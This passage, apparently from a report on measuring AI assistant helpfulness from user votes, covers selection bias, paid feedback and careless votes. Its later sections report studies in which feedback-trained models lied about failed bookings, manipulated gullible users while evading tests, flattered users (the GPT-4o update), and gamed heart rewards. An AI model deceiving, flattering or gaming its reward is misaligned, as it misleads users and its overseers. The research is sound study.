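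If the company assumes that the 80 people who never replied resemble the 120 who eventually did, it can make a single estimate of 20% × 80% + 80% × 90% = 88%. This estimate is much safer than one based on the first replies alone, because it requires an assumption about only 40% of the non-respondents instead of all of them.

Following up with users is harder for a company that runs an AI assistant than for an ordinary survey. Users may not remember one response among dozens, so the company has to show it to them again, and they may dislike being reminded that it kept the conversation. If the company has separated conversations from user accounts, it can't contact them. One benefit of the delay is that users may know by then whether the code ran or the recipe worked.

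### When a biased figure can still track change

A team can tell whether its assistant is improving from a biased approval share, as long as *b*/*a* stays the same. The odds of a thumbs-up are then a fixed multiple of the odds of a helpful response, so both change by the same factor. A rise in approval from 70% to 80%, for example, means both odds were multiplied by 1.71. The team can trust the direction of the change but not its size in percentage points. The helpful share would have risen from 90% to 94% for the excellent assistant, and from 50% to 63% for the mediocre one.

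The eBay model by Hui and colleagues shows that people can learn a lot from biased ratings when the bias is steady. After 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time. But identifying a seller's type is easier than estimating what share of sales went well.

Detecting a small improvement requires *b*/*a* to stay nearly constant. A 10% fall in the ratio lifts the approval share from 70% to 72% with no change in helpfulness, and many real updates have an effect no larger than that. The ratio is most likely to hold over short periods in which the buttons, the users and their tasks stay the same. An A/B test is therefore safer than comparing one month with another, but it can still give a misleading result when the versions differ in tone, length or confidence.

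A team can measure the ratio *b*/*a* by having people judge a random sample of responses. If the judges found 176 of 200 responses helpful, or 88%, in a month with a 70% approval share, the ratio would be 7.33 ÷ 2.33, or about 3.1. If approval later rose to 80% and the ratio stayed the same, the helpful share would be 93%. With only 200 judgements, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 5. The team should measure it again after any change to the buttons, the mix of users or the assistant's style.

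## Paying for votes with credits and other rewards

A *usage credit* is extra use of the assistant that a company gives as a reward. Giving users a credit for each vote will probably bring in more votes, but whether it improves the estimate of the helpful share depends on who responds to the offer.

The excellent assistant helps with 90% of requests but has an approval share of only 70% because unhappy users vote more. Suppose credits bring in 9,400 extra votes a month, for a total of 10,000. If the reward appeals equally to happy and unhappy users, about 90% of the extra votes will be thumbs up, and the approval share will rise to 89%. If the reward instead makes every user about 17 times as likely to vote, unhappy users will be just as overrepresented as before, and the share will stay at 70%.

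### Two proposals

Companies often limit how much each person can use an assistant, because every answer costs money to produce. In *Crowdsourcing Feedback for Large Language Models by Granting Query Credits*, Smith and Azose (2023) propose letting users earn extra queries by scoring responses. The company would save on hiring and training raters, and users could keep working after they reached their limit. Smith and Azose published the idea on Technical Disclosure Commons, a site where inventors describe ideas publicly, often to stop others from patenting them.

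Users could score a response to one of their own earlier queries, to a query from the developer or a testing system, or to another user's query if that user had agreed. The company would check the scores against ratings it already had, or against the distribution of other users' scores. Neither check works for a response that only one person has seen, as is the case with most ordinary votes.

A more detailed plan, written while Microsoft's Bing Chat was in beta, borrows from Microsoft Rewards, which gives people points for searching the web. In the plan's example, a user named Bob receives 100 credits a month, each worth about one cent. A query costs him one credit, or two after the fifth query in a session. He can earn more by giving feedback, which passes through a spam filter. A good piece of feedback takes about five minutes, so in an hour he can complete 12 and earn 1,000 credits, worth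 $10. Five minutes of feedback a week would earn him enough for nearly 100 extra queries, and an hour or two a week would earn him $520 to $1,040 a year. Users with a record of good feedback would earn at a higher rate.

At Bob's hourly rate, one cent pays for 3.6 seconds of work. That may be fair for a vote on a response the user received, since the user has usually read it already. But one cent is too little for a vote on a response someone else received, which could take minutes to read and check.

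The plan includes a list of its own drawbacks. It would make money a bigger part of searching for information and using AI, both of which now somewhat resemble public goods. The payments could also seem very small. Microsoft Rewards, the closest existing program, gave a $5 gift card for 380 to 1,520 searches, or about 0.3 to 1.3 cents per search. People with few credits might have to spend longer finding information elsewhere. The plan would also reward contributions to sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub, which could seem to put a price on work that people now do for free. Paying for votes raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since people who vote to be helpful may not like being offered a cent for it.

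### What companies have tried

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it ran a feedback contest from November 30 to December 31, 2022. Under the rules in *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), up to twenty people could each win $500 in credits for OpenAI's API, the paid service through which developers use its models. People could enter as often as they liked but win only once. Three OpenAI employees were to judge whether an entry helped the company understand realistic harms, whether it was new, and whether it suggested ways to get feedback from a wider range of people.

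The contest rewarded written reports of problems, such as harmful or untruthful answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that entrants submitted these through a separate Google form rather than the thumbs. The entries therefore can't show how often ChatGPT helped people, but a contest is a sensible way to look for unknown risks. At one cent each, the maximum prize money of $10,000 would have bought a million votes, but one original report of a serious harm could easily be worth more.

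The startup Yupp rewarded everyday judgements on a much larger scale. According to Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, users saw responses from two different models to each prompt and had to choose the better one and explain why. They then received a digital scratch card with a random number of credits. Users could cash out these credits or spend them on the site, according to PaidFromSurveys' *Yupp.ai Review*.

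Yupp launched in June 2025 and had shut down by March 2026, according to the newsletter Failory, despite having 1.3 million users and collecting millions of preferences a month. It had added a "Help Me Choose" feature because users grew tired of comparing answers. ChainCatcher's *The AI model evaluation platform Yupp will cease operations* reports that the chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, gave users 15 days to download their data. The company had raised $33 million in seed funding.

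Yupp's numbers suggest that many people will judge answers regularly for a reward. But the site also offered free access to hundreds of models, so we can't tell how much of the activity was due to the credits. Its closure was a business failure and isn't evidence that the judgements were inaccurate. But because users chose between two responses, even perfect judgements would not have shown what share of responses were helpful.

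There is no clear case from 2025 or 2026 of an assistant that gave users credits for ordinary thumbs votes. The best evidence on how payment affects feedback comes from online reviews.

### Experiments on paid reviews

In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) analyzed an experiment that Airbnb ran from April 2014 to May 2016 on about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. If a guest had not written a review by eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for writing a review. Guests had to use the coupon within a year, on a stay costing at least $75.

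The coupon raised the share of guests who wrote a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If the coupon did not change what the other guests wrote, the extra reviews averaged about 4.3 stars. Of these, 49% gave five stars, compared with 63% of the reviews in the group without coupons. The coupon therefore seems to have drawn reviews from guests who were less satisfied than the usual reviewers.

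The coupon group's reviews came from cheaper and shorter trips, and Fradkin and Holtz infer that the offer appealed most to guests on a budget. Even when offered a coupon, guests who had complained to Airbnb about their stay were less likely than others to write a review. About 65% of the guests who earned a coupon would have written a review after an ordinary reminder, so Airbnb rewarded them unnecessarily.

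The extra reviews did not increase the listings' revenue or the number of nights booked. Part of the reason is specific to Airbnb, where most of these listings soon got a review anyway and the site rounded average ratings to the nearest half star. But Fradkin and Holtz also found that, for the same number of stars, paid reviews followed worse stays than unpaid ones. If votes work the same way, some paid users will give a thumbs-up to answers that did not help them. The researchers' best guess is that the program cost around $250,000, or about $6 per extra review.

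In *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, Cabral and Li (2012) tested rewards for feedback by selling identical USB drives on eBay. Some listings offered buyers $1 or $2 for their "honest feedback", a large reward for a product that sold for about $4. To find out how rewards affect ratings of bad service, they shipped some of the drives two weeks late.

| Reward | Left feedback, fast shipping | Left feedback, slow shipping | Positive share of feedback, slow shipping |
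|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 of 46 (76%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| $1 | 23 of 29 (79%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| $2 | 14 of 15 (93%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |

All the feedback on fast deliveries was positive. Feedback on late deliveries became more positive as the reward rose, although the service was equally bad. With so few sales, this could be chance, but a regression on all 201 sales also linked the $2 reward to more positive feedback. Cabral and Li conclude that rewards can buy feedback but also bias it.

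*A Dollar for Your Thoughts* suggests that buyers may have been returning a favor. In the first phase of the experiment, a research assistant mistakenly paid the $1 before buyers had left any feedback. Buyers left feedback on 48 of the 60 sales in that phase, which included sales with no reward, and on 48 of 60 in the next phase, when the payment depended on feedback. The paper's later journal version also finds that reciprocity fits the results better than financial self-interest.

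The Airbnb and eBay results may differ because of who paid for the ratings. Airbnb paid guests to rate their hosts, and the ratings fell, whereas the eBay sellers paid buyers to rate the sellers themselves, and the ratings of bad service rose. An AI company that gives credits for votes on its own assistant is in the same position as the eBay sellers. Users may not feel they owe anything in return for a credit worth one cent, but a company that offers larger rewards should expect gratitude to make some votes more favorable.

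Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, has long rewarded reviewers with access to its content, which is the closest thing to a usage credit. After a new visitor has viewed three items, such as salaries or reviews, Glassdoor asks for a review before it shows any more. *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, by Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, compared reviews written at this point with voluntary ones, using 188,623 reviews from 2013 to 2016.

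The voluntary reviews were more extreme. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the reviewers, voluntary reviewers were 4.3 percentage points more likely to give five stars and 1.4 points more likely to give one. The average ratings differed by only 0.035 stars, but that changed how some industries ranked. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the reviews written for access, but below it in the voluntary ones.

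Marinescu and colleagues think the incentive brings in people with moderate opinions. This is plausible, but visitors who only want to see salaries might pick a middling rating without much thought, and that would make the reviews look less extreme too. The Glassdoor data can't separate these explanations because nobody knows what all employees think of their employers.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 639 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some had to review their employer to receive the study's 20-cent fee, and others could decline and still be paid. Everyone in the compulsory group wrote a review, so their ratings showed what the voluntary ratings would have looked like without selection. With no incentive, the voluntary reviews were more negative than the compulsory ones. Two of the five incentives increased the response rate and reduced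 this bias. One was a 15-cent bonus (75% of the fee), and the other was a request to think about how the review would help other people.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to pay for votes, and an AI company could copy the design by requiring an answer from a small group of volunteers. Other research provides some support. According to UC Davis' *People Who Contribute Least in Crowdsourcing Can Do the Most*, ratings in large online experiments, such as one with a simulated ferry system, became more accurate when people earned rewards for giving them.

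Votes are riskier to pay for than reviews because users can earn rewards with less effort. An Airbnb guest could earn a coupon only after paying for a stay, so guests had little to gain from writing careless reviews. A user of an assistant can produce a new response in seconds and vote on it. However, a smaller share of the money would go to people who need no reward. If credits raised the number of votes from 600 to 10,000, users would have cast only about 6% of the paid votes without them.

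### Setting the terms

The company should pay the same for a thumbs-up as for a thumbs-down, and both should take the same effort. Users should get the credit on the first click, because if they have to complete a form after a thumbs-down to earn it, a thumbs-up becomes the quicker way to get paid. If the company refunds the cost of answers that get a thumbs-down, which seems fair to the user, a thumbs-down becomes worth more than a thumbs-up, and some users will start to vote down answers that helped them.

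In March 2012, Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, began letting sellers offer buyers a small reward for written reviews. According to Cabral and Li, Taobao paid the reward if a program judged the comment informative, whether it was positive or negative. In one listing the reward was half a yuan. A program can check whether a comment mentions the product's main features, but it can't check a thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote this way because the vote has no text.

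The size of the credit matters too. If a query costs one credit and a vote earns one, a user who votes on every answer never reaches the usage limit. At one cent per vote, someone who clicked every 3.6 seconds would cast 1,000 votes and earn $10 in an hour, and a simple script could cast the votes for them. To collect credits, people might also send throwaway prompts, such as easy sums, that the assistant will nearly always get right. These prompts would cost the company money and, if the votes on them were honest, would raise the approval share.

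A cap solves much of this. If each user can earn credits for at most 20 votes a month, nobody can make more than 20 cents a month, and 10,000 paid votes in a month must come from at least 500 people. The company should still accept votes beyond the cap but keep them separate from the paid ones, since people cast them for different reasons.

Even with a cap, the credits appeal most to people who have run out of queries, and extra queries are worth nothing to people who never reach their limit. Suppose that users near their limit receive 30% of the responses but cast 80% of the paid votes. If they bring harder tasks, so that the assistant helps them 83% of the time and everyone else 93% of the time, the true helpful share is 90% but the approval share is 85%. The company can reweight the votes by how close each user was to the limit, if it recorded this when they voted. It can also let users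 choose another reward, as Microsoft Rewards does by letting people donate their points to a cause.

A more thorough solution is to offer the credit only on responses the company picks at random. Users then can't earn more by sending throwaway prompts, because they don't know which response will carry an offer. Heavy users will still see more offers, but only in proportion to the responses they receive, which is correct for estimating the share of all responses that helped.

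### Detecting careless votes

Some signs of carelessness are easy to record but can mislead. Examples include a vote on a long answer less than a second after it appears, strict alternation between up and down, and a long run of identical votes. Many assistants display their text gradually, so a user may have read most of an answer by the time it is complete. Someone who votes up ten times in a row may simply be satisfied. If the assistant helps with 90% of requests, about 35% of honest users would vote up on all ten.

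Deleting the votes of users who look careless can also introduce bias. Out of 20 votes, a person who clicks at random will cast about ten thumbs down, and a typical honest user of this assistant will cast about two. If a team removed everyone with eight or more, it would also remove honest users whose requests the assistant handles badly, which would delete some of the most important complaints and raise the approval share.

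Smith and Azose's first check compares users' scores with known ratings. A company could mix in responses whose quality it knows, such as one with an obvious arithmetic error, and see whether users rate them correctly. Someone who clicks at random has a 3% chance of getting five such tests right, while a careful user who is right 95% of the time has a 77% chance. If the company allows one mistake, 98% of careful users will pass, but so will 19% of random clickers.

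Google similarly tests the people who answer its paid surveys. According to Google's *Redeem rewards*, some surveys in its Opinion Rewards program pay nothing and measure the quality of respondents. Those who answer truthfully have the best chance of receiving more surveys and credits.

Tests with known answers suit questions of fact much better than questions of helpfulness. A correct explanation of American tax law does not help a user who lives in Canada and forgot to mention it, and the company has no rating that would show this. The tests also have to use responses to other people's questions, because a company should not plant errors in answers that users may rely on. A user could therefore rate the test responses carefully and still vote at random on answers to their own questions, without anyone being able to tell.

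Their other check, comparing each score with other users' scores, can discourage honesty. Suppose a response helps 90% of the people who see it, and the company pays only for votes that match the majority. An honest voter will earn the credit 90% of the time, while someone who clicks thumbs up without reading will earn it every time. The company would be paying users to guess what others think, and the 10% who weren't helped would lose the credit if they voted honestly.

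Cabral and Li cite more sophisticated payment rules economists have designed to make honesty the best strategy. But rules that compare people's reports need several people to have experienced the same thing. In a private conversation with an assistant, usually only the user has seen the response, and only they know what they needed it for.

A better check for personal judgements is to show users a response they voted on a few days earlier and ask them to vote again, without reminding them of their first vote. This requires no outside opinion of the response. If careful users always repeat their vote and random clickers repeat it half the time, a match rate of 90% means that about 20% of the votes were random. The check will overestimate carelessness if some people change their minds for good reasons, for example because code they had voted for later failed, so asking users why they changed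 their vote would help.

### What $100 buys

Suppose that a credit worth one cent raises the vote rate in the invented month from 0.6% to 10%, so the company gets 10,000 votes for $100. Suppose also that the true helpful share is 90% and that the credit removes all selection bias, so carelessness is the only source of error. If a fifth of the votes are random clicks, the 8,000 honest votes include 7,200 thumbs up and the 2,000 random ones include about 1,000. The approval share is then about 8,200 / 10,000, or 82%.

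The result depends on how careless users click. Some will always choose the same thumb, perhaps because it comes first.

| Careless share of votes | Approval share if they click at random | Approval share if they always click thumbs up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 86% | 91% |
| 20% | 82% | 92% |
| 50% | 70% | 95% |

The 82% is eight points too low, even though the margin of error with 10,000 votes is less than one percentage point. By the standard Meng applied to surveys, it is about as accurate as honest verdicts on 14 randomly chosen responses. If the team knew that exactly 20% of the votes were random, it could correct the figure by subtracting the 1,000 expected random thumbs up and dividing the remaining 7,200 by the 8,000 honest votes, which gives 90%. If it wrongly believed that only 10% were random, the corrected figure would be 86%.

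For the same $100, the company could pay 50 cents each for 200 judgements on randomly selected responses. If every user asked for a judgement replied carefully, an observed share of 90% would have a 95% interval from 85% to 93%. This estimate would be far less precise than the credit scheme's but much closer to the truth. Users also couldn't earn more by clicking faster, because each would get one offer, for one response that the company chose.

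Not everyone will reply, even for 50 cents. If half do, the company has to ask 400 people to get 200 judgements, and selection bias returns. But the expected result would fall to 82% only if dissatisfied users were about twice as likely as satisfied ones to reply. So the random sample is better for estimating the helpful share, unless the company has good evidence that careless votes are rare.

Credits look better for comparing two versions of the assistant. To distinguish a helpful share of 90% from one of 92%, a team needs about 3,200 honest votes per version, which would cost $1,600 at 50 cents each. If a fifth of the votes are random, the measured shares become 82% and 83.6%, and the team needs about 8,700 votes per version. At one cent each, those votes would cost $87.

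The comparison is valid only if both versions attract the same proportion of careless votes. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because the responses can change how people vote. If one version writes longer answers and more people vote without reading them, the share of votes cast at random might rise from 20% to 25%. The approval share would then drop from 82% to 80%, and the team would think the longer answers were less helpful.

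### Getting more votes without paying

The cheapest reward is a thank-you. Frik and colleagues found that the products they inspected rarely thanked people for feedback. Some displayed only "feedback submitted" or a check mark that faded. In the test of eBay's prototype, participants liked a brief thank-you message at the bottom of the screen, and several said it made them think the company would take their feedback seriously. The message appeared after they had given feedback, so it could at most encourage them to vote again.

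Products also rarely explained what users would gain. Frik and colleagues point out that a line such as "your feedback will help improve the model" describes a benefit to the company. They add that asking for "helpful feedback" can discourage people by implying that some feedback is unwelcome. A more convincing message would name a specific fault that earlier votes had helped to fix. But if it mentions only fixed faults, it may encourage thumbs-down votes more than thumbs-up, so it should also give examples of good answers that votes helped to preserve.

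The experiment by Marinescu and colleagues suggests that the appeal should be neutral. The researchers succeeded when they asked people to consider how their review would help others. They also tried asking people to expose the worst employers or highlight the best ones, but they do not list either request among the incentives that raised responses and reduced bias. For an assistant, "Your vote helps us see which answers work" would be closer to the successful wording than "Help us catch bad answers".

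Curiosity can also motivate people. In July 2014 Airbnb began hiding guests' and hosts' reviews of each other until both had written one or 14 days had passed. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found that people wrote more reviews under this system. They attribute the increase to people's curiosity about the other side's review, their wish to make their own visible, or both. Ratings fell, because people had less opportunity to retaliate or return a compliment. An assistant doesn't review its users, but it could show them how other people voted on similar answers. It should do this only after they vote, and even then they might adjust their later votes to fit in.

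Finally, a company can ask for a vote when the user is likely to have an opinion and a few seconds to spare, but the choice of moment can easily bias the result. For example, a company might ask when a user copies an answer, since the user has evidently read some of it. Suppose that people copy 60% of helpful answers and 10% of unhelpful ones. Then 98% of the excellent assistant's copied answers would be helpful, and so would 86% of the mediocre assistant's, even though only 50% of all the mediocre assistant's answers are helpful.

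The company can avoid this by picking the response at random first, then waiting for a pause before asking about it. If it picked one response in 50 during the invented month, it would make 2,000 requests, and a 10% reply rate would give 200 free judgements, as many as the $100 bought at 50 cents each. But because nine in ten people wouldn't reply, the free judgements would be much more exposed to selection bias than the paid ones. It may be worth offering payment to a random subset of people to see whether the answers change.

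## What a vote says about helpfulness

If users voted on every response in the invented month, the team would have 100,000 votes, with no selection bias and almost no sampling error. The approval share could still misestimate the helpful share, because people approve of some responses that don't help them and disapprove of some that do.

### If every user voted

Let *h* be the helpful share, *u* the chance that a helpful response gets a thumbs-up, and *w* the chance that an unhelpful one does. When everyone votes,

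approval share = *h* × *u* + (1 − *h*) × *w*

If users judged perfectly, *u* would be 100% and *w* would be 0%. Suppose instead that they approve of 95% of helpful responses and 40% of unhelpful ones. The table also shows what happens if unhelpful responses become more convincing and users approve of 80% of them.

| | Approval share if *w* = 40% | Approval share if *w* = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent assistant (*h* = 90%) | 89.5% | 93.5% |
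| Mediocre assistant (*h* = 50%) | 67.5% | 87.5% |

In the first column, the excellent assistant's approval share is almost exactly right, but only because the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out. The mediocre assistant's share is 17.5 points too high. If its bad answers become more convincing, its share rises by another 20 points even though it is no more helpful. It then looks nearly as good as an excellent assistant whose errors are easy to spot.

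Mistaken votes also make real improvements harder to detect. If *u* and *w* stay the same, the approval share changes by only *u* − *w* (here 0.55) times the change in the helpful share. An update that raised the helpful share by two points would raise the approval share by only 1.1 points, and a team would need about three times as many votes to detect it as it would if no votes were mistaken.

### What users can't see when they vote

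*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the reasons people approve of bad responses. People like responses that support their views. They vote soon after reading, but the harm may appear much later. They don't see or understand everything the assistant did. A few may vote for harmful behavior to encourage more of it.

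One of the paper's test cases shows how both kinds of vote can be misleading. A user asks an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. If the assistant falsely reports that the booking succeeded, the user is pleased and gives a thumbs-up. If it admits the error, the user is annoyed and may give a thumbs-down, even though the honest answer leaves time to book another way.

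Votes on factual answers have a similar problem. Someone who asks when a medicine expires after opening usually doesn't know the answer. A confident wrong answer looks the same to them as a right one, so they can vote only on whether the answer was clear, polite and plausible. An assistant could improve on all three without getting more facts right.

On contested questions, users may vote on something other than accuracy, even when they could check it. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI point out that people who evaluate responses in value-sensitive settings rarely judge correctness alone, because they also weigh competing values. A thumbs-down on advice about moving a parent into a care home could mean that the assistant got the costs wrong, sounded cold, or put the family's convenience before the parent's wishes. The team can't tell from the vote which of these problems to fix,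 and each would need a different fix.

Hitzig and colleagues tried to recover the reasons behind people's preferences by pairing contested prompts with explicit grading criteria. Researchers can use these criteria to inspect why a crowd preferred one response. Scores based on the criteria also predicted human rankings that the method had not used. A product team could do something similar for a few sensitive topics, but it would have to ask people for much more than a vote.

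### Better work and lower ratings

People can also undervalue help that takes effort. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 American workers each wrote two business documents with an AI assistant. One was a proposal on whether a city should adopt a four-day week for its employees, and the other advised a client on introducing hybrid work.

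For the first document, the researchers randomly assigned 153 of the workers to an assistant that made them plan before it wrote a draft. After they typed a request, one panel had questions about who the reader was, what message they wanted to convey and what they hoped to achieve. A second panel offered possible lines of analysis, a structure and issues to consider, to help them break the task down. The other 144 had an ordinary chat window beside an editable document. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second document.

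A language model graded the essays on seven qualities, each from 1 to 4. On the first document, the planning group's average was 0.09 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.16. On the second, when nobody had the planning panels, the same group's average was still 0.07 points higher. These gains are small, about 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations.

Human raters scored a random fifth of the essays and found larger advantages of 0.44 and 0.43 points. But they saw the essays with their original formatting, which the researchers had removed for the language model. The planning group's essays had more headings, so presentation may account for part of the larger gap.

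The planning group nevertheless rated the AI as less helpful.

| First document | Ordinary assistant | Planning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "How helpful did you find the AI tool?" (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.40 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 5) | 4.09 | 3.78 |
| Mental load (1 to 10) | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Average time on the task | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Recalled the topic three days later | 46% | 65% |

Nearly all the participants answered the survey, so selection bias can't explain the result. If Microsoft had chosen between the two versions by asking users how helpful each one was, it would have dropped the version that led to better essays.

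The users may still have been right. The planning assistant took almost 12 minutes longer, and a small gain in quality may not have been worth the wait for someone who wanted an adequate brief quickly. The users did have some reason to care about quality, because each of the five best briefs on each topic earned a £20 bonus. But they could not know that planning had improved their briefs, because they had not seen what they would have written without it. They could notice the extra time immediately, but only someone comparing the two groups could see the improvement.

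The researchers did not preregister the experiment by publishing their analysis plan beforehand, so they had more freedom to choose which results to emphasize. Only 159 people returned for the memory test, and the size of the effect on recall is very uncertain. The test was easy, since participants only had to name the topic. The most important limit here is that the helpfulness rating came from a questionnaire about the whole tool, not from thumbs on single responses. Both averages were above 4 out of 5, so both versions might have received mostly thumbs up in a two-way vote.

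The pattern is still believable because it appears elsewhere. Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which students learned more from active classes but felt they had learned less. They also cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People seem to treat ease as a sign of progress, and an assistant can make work feel easy without improving the result.

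### Likes and well-being

In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to spend at least 15 minutes writing about things or people they were grateful for, an exercise meant to improve well-being. About half had an AI that offered to continue their sentences. The other 199 had an AI that asked questions to help them reflect, and they could give each question a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

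Of those 199 people, 110 rated at least one question, and on average they gave a thumbs-up to almost 87% of the questions they rated. People with a higher thumbs-up rate also reported a better experience of using the system (correlation 0.33). But the thumbs-up rate had no significant correlation with changes in life satisfaction, gratitude, the balance of good and bad feelings, or the sense of being uplifted by other people's goodness (correlations from −0.09 to 0.15).

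With only 110 people, a correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value from about −0.04 to 0.32, so these results can't rule out a moderate relationship. Many participants probably liked every question they rated, which would leave little variation in the ratings. The change in well-being also came from the whole writing session, and the questions were only part of it.

The study also includes some evidence that liking and benefit can go together. People rated the sentence-completing AI as more pleasant and easier to use than the one that asked questions, and its users' positive feelings increased more. They also reported feeling less ownership of the text, so which version helped more depends on what the exercise was for. A company that sells a well-being app would need to measure well-being directly, because the likes mainly reflected the experience of using the app.

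### Approval of conversations that may mislead

The largest published set of votes on an assistant raises a more serious concern. In Claude's data, Sharma and colleagues tracked conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, their value judgments or their actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it called someone's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

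Severe cases were rare in ordinary use. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined 563,612 interactions with votes from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the votes were thumbs up. Conversations that an AI classifier had flagged for a moderate or severe risk had above-average thumbs-up rates for all three kinds of distortion. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it did not arise simply because people vote more generously on personal topics than on programming.

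The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The thumbs-up rate was again above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to the regret users often expressed in those conversations. Votes can therefore reflect harm that users notice but may not reflect the harm of being misled, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy does not know that something went wrong.

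In their appendix, Sharma and colleagues advise against comparing rates in the voted data directly with those in general use, because users choose whether to vote and may do so mostly when a conversation was notably helpful or notably bad. This selection could by itself produce the higher approval. If people who confide in Claude are more likely than other users to vote when they are pleased, their conversations will have a higher thumbs-up rate even if they are pleased no more often.

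The classifier made mistakes, and a user might have voted on one harmless response in a conversation that was troubling as a whole. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The data do not establish that users prefer to be misled, but they are good reason not to treat a thumbs-up as evidence that a conversation was safe.

The overall approval share would not have revealed the problem, because flagged conversations stayed below 10% of the sample. The share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while flagged conversations became more common. They can't explain most of that rise. Even if they had grown from none to 10% of the sample and all received a thumbs-up, compared with 80% of other conversations, the overall share would have risen by only two points. Better models may explain much of the rest.

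### The GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI said the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

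OpenAI scores its models' responses during training with several reward signals, and the April update added one based on votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes were probably not the only cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. But the company acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable responses and had likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

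Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

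OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI mistakenly rewarded the model for approval during training and then relied on approval to check the result. The model learned to win approval partly by pleasing people. A model that has learned to earn thumbs up should do well in a test that counts them, whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. OpenAI's A/B tests also considered side-by-side preferences and usage, but a flattering model could do well on those too.

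A company that never trains on votes can still make the second mistake. Suppose all users vote, and 10,000 of the 100,000 responses in the invented month are about a user's own plan, which has a serious flaw. The current version points out the flaw. This helps all of these users, but only 60% give it a thumbs-up. A new version praises the plan, which helps none of them, but 90% give it a thumbs-up. On the other 90,000 responses, both versions help 90% of the time and users vote accurately.

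| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up on flawed plans | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Thumbs up on everything else | 81,000 | 81,000 |
| Approval share | 87% | 90% |
| Helpful share | 91% | 81% |

The team would choose the new version, although it helps 10,000 fewer times. With so many votes, the three-point difference is far too large to be due to chance. If the company chose each release this way, it could end up with a very flattering assistant without ever training on votes.

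A company that does train on votes can catch the problem by testing the model on something other than approval. Most of the changes OpenAI announced after the withdrawal were of this kind. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and committed to blocking launches over a model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had also changed how it uses feedback and was looking for better ways to tell whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, not only whether an answer pleases them when they read it.

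### Training on approval before and since

Williams and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure a few months before it happened. In their 2024 simulations, other language models played the users and gave a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, positive or negative feedback on its responses. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on this feedback and collected more. Within a few rounds, the model learned to lie about failed bookings, encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agree with extreme political opinions.

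In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from clues in their background and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A company that checked a few dozen ordinary conversations would therefore probably find nothing wrong, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behavior too. Extra safety training and filtering by other models only partly solved the problem, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

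These experiments are old and used a model far weaker than today's. The researchers also designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior and wrote the 2% to sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The results show what training on votes can do under bad conditions, but they can't show how often it happens in a real product.

Later evidence from real assistants is milder but points the same way. The model that Han and colleagues trained hardest to earn hearts received 28% more of them, but it scored lower on separate measures of helpfulness and safety, and its tone became more positive and bubbly. When the researchers made the incentive too strong, the model began to end its responses with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so training may have favored goodbyes as an easy way to earn one.

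The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on hearts also gave low scores to valid refusals, because people seldom react warmly when an assistant refuses a request, even if it should refuse. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety score to offset the problem. They warn that the heart-based score, used alone, would put too much weight on a positive tone.

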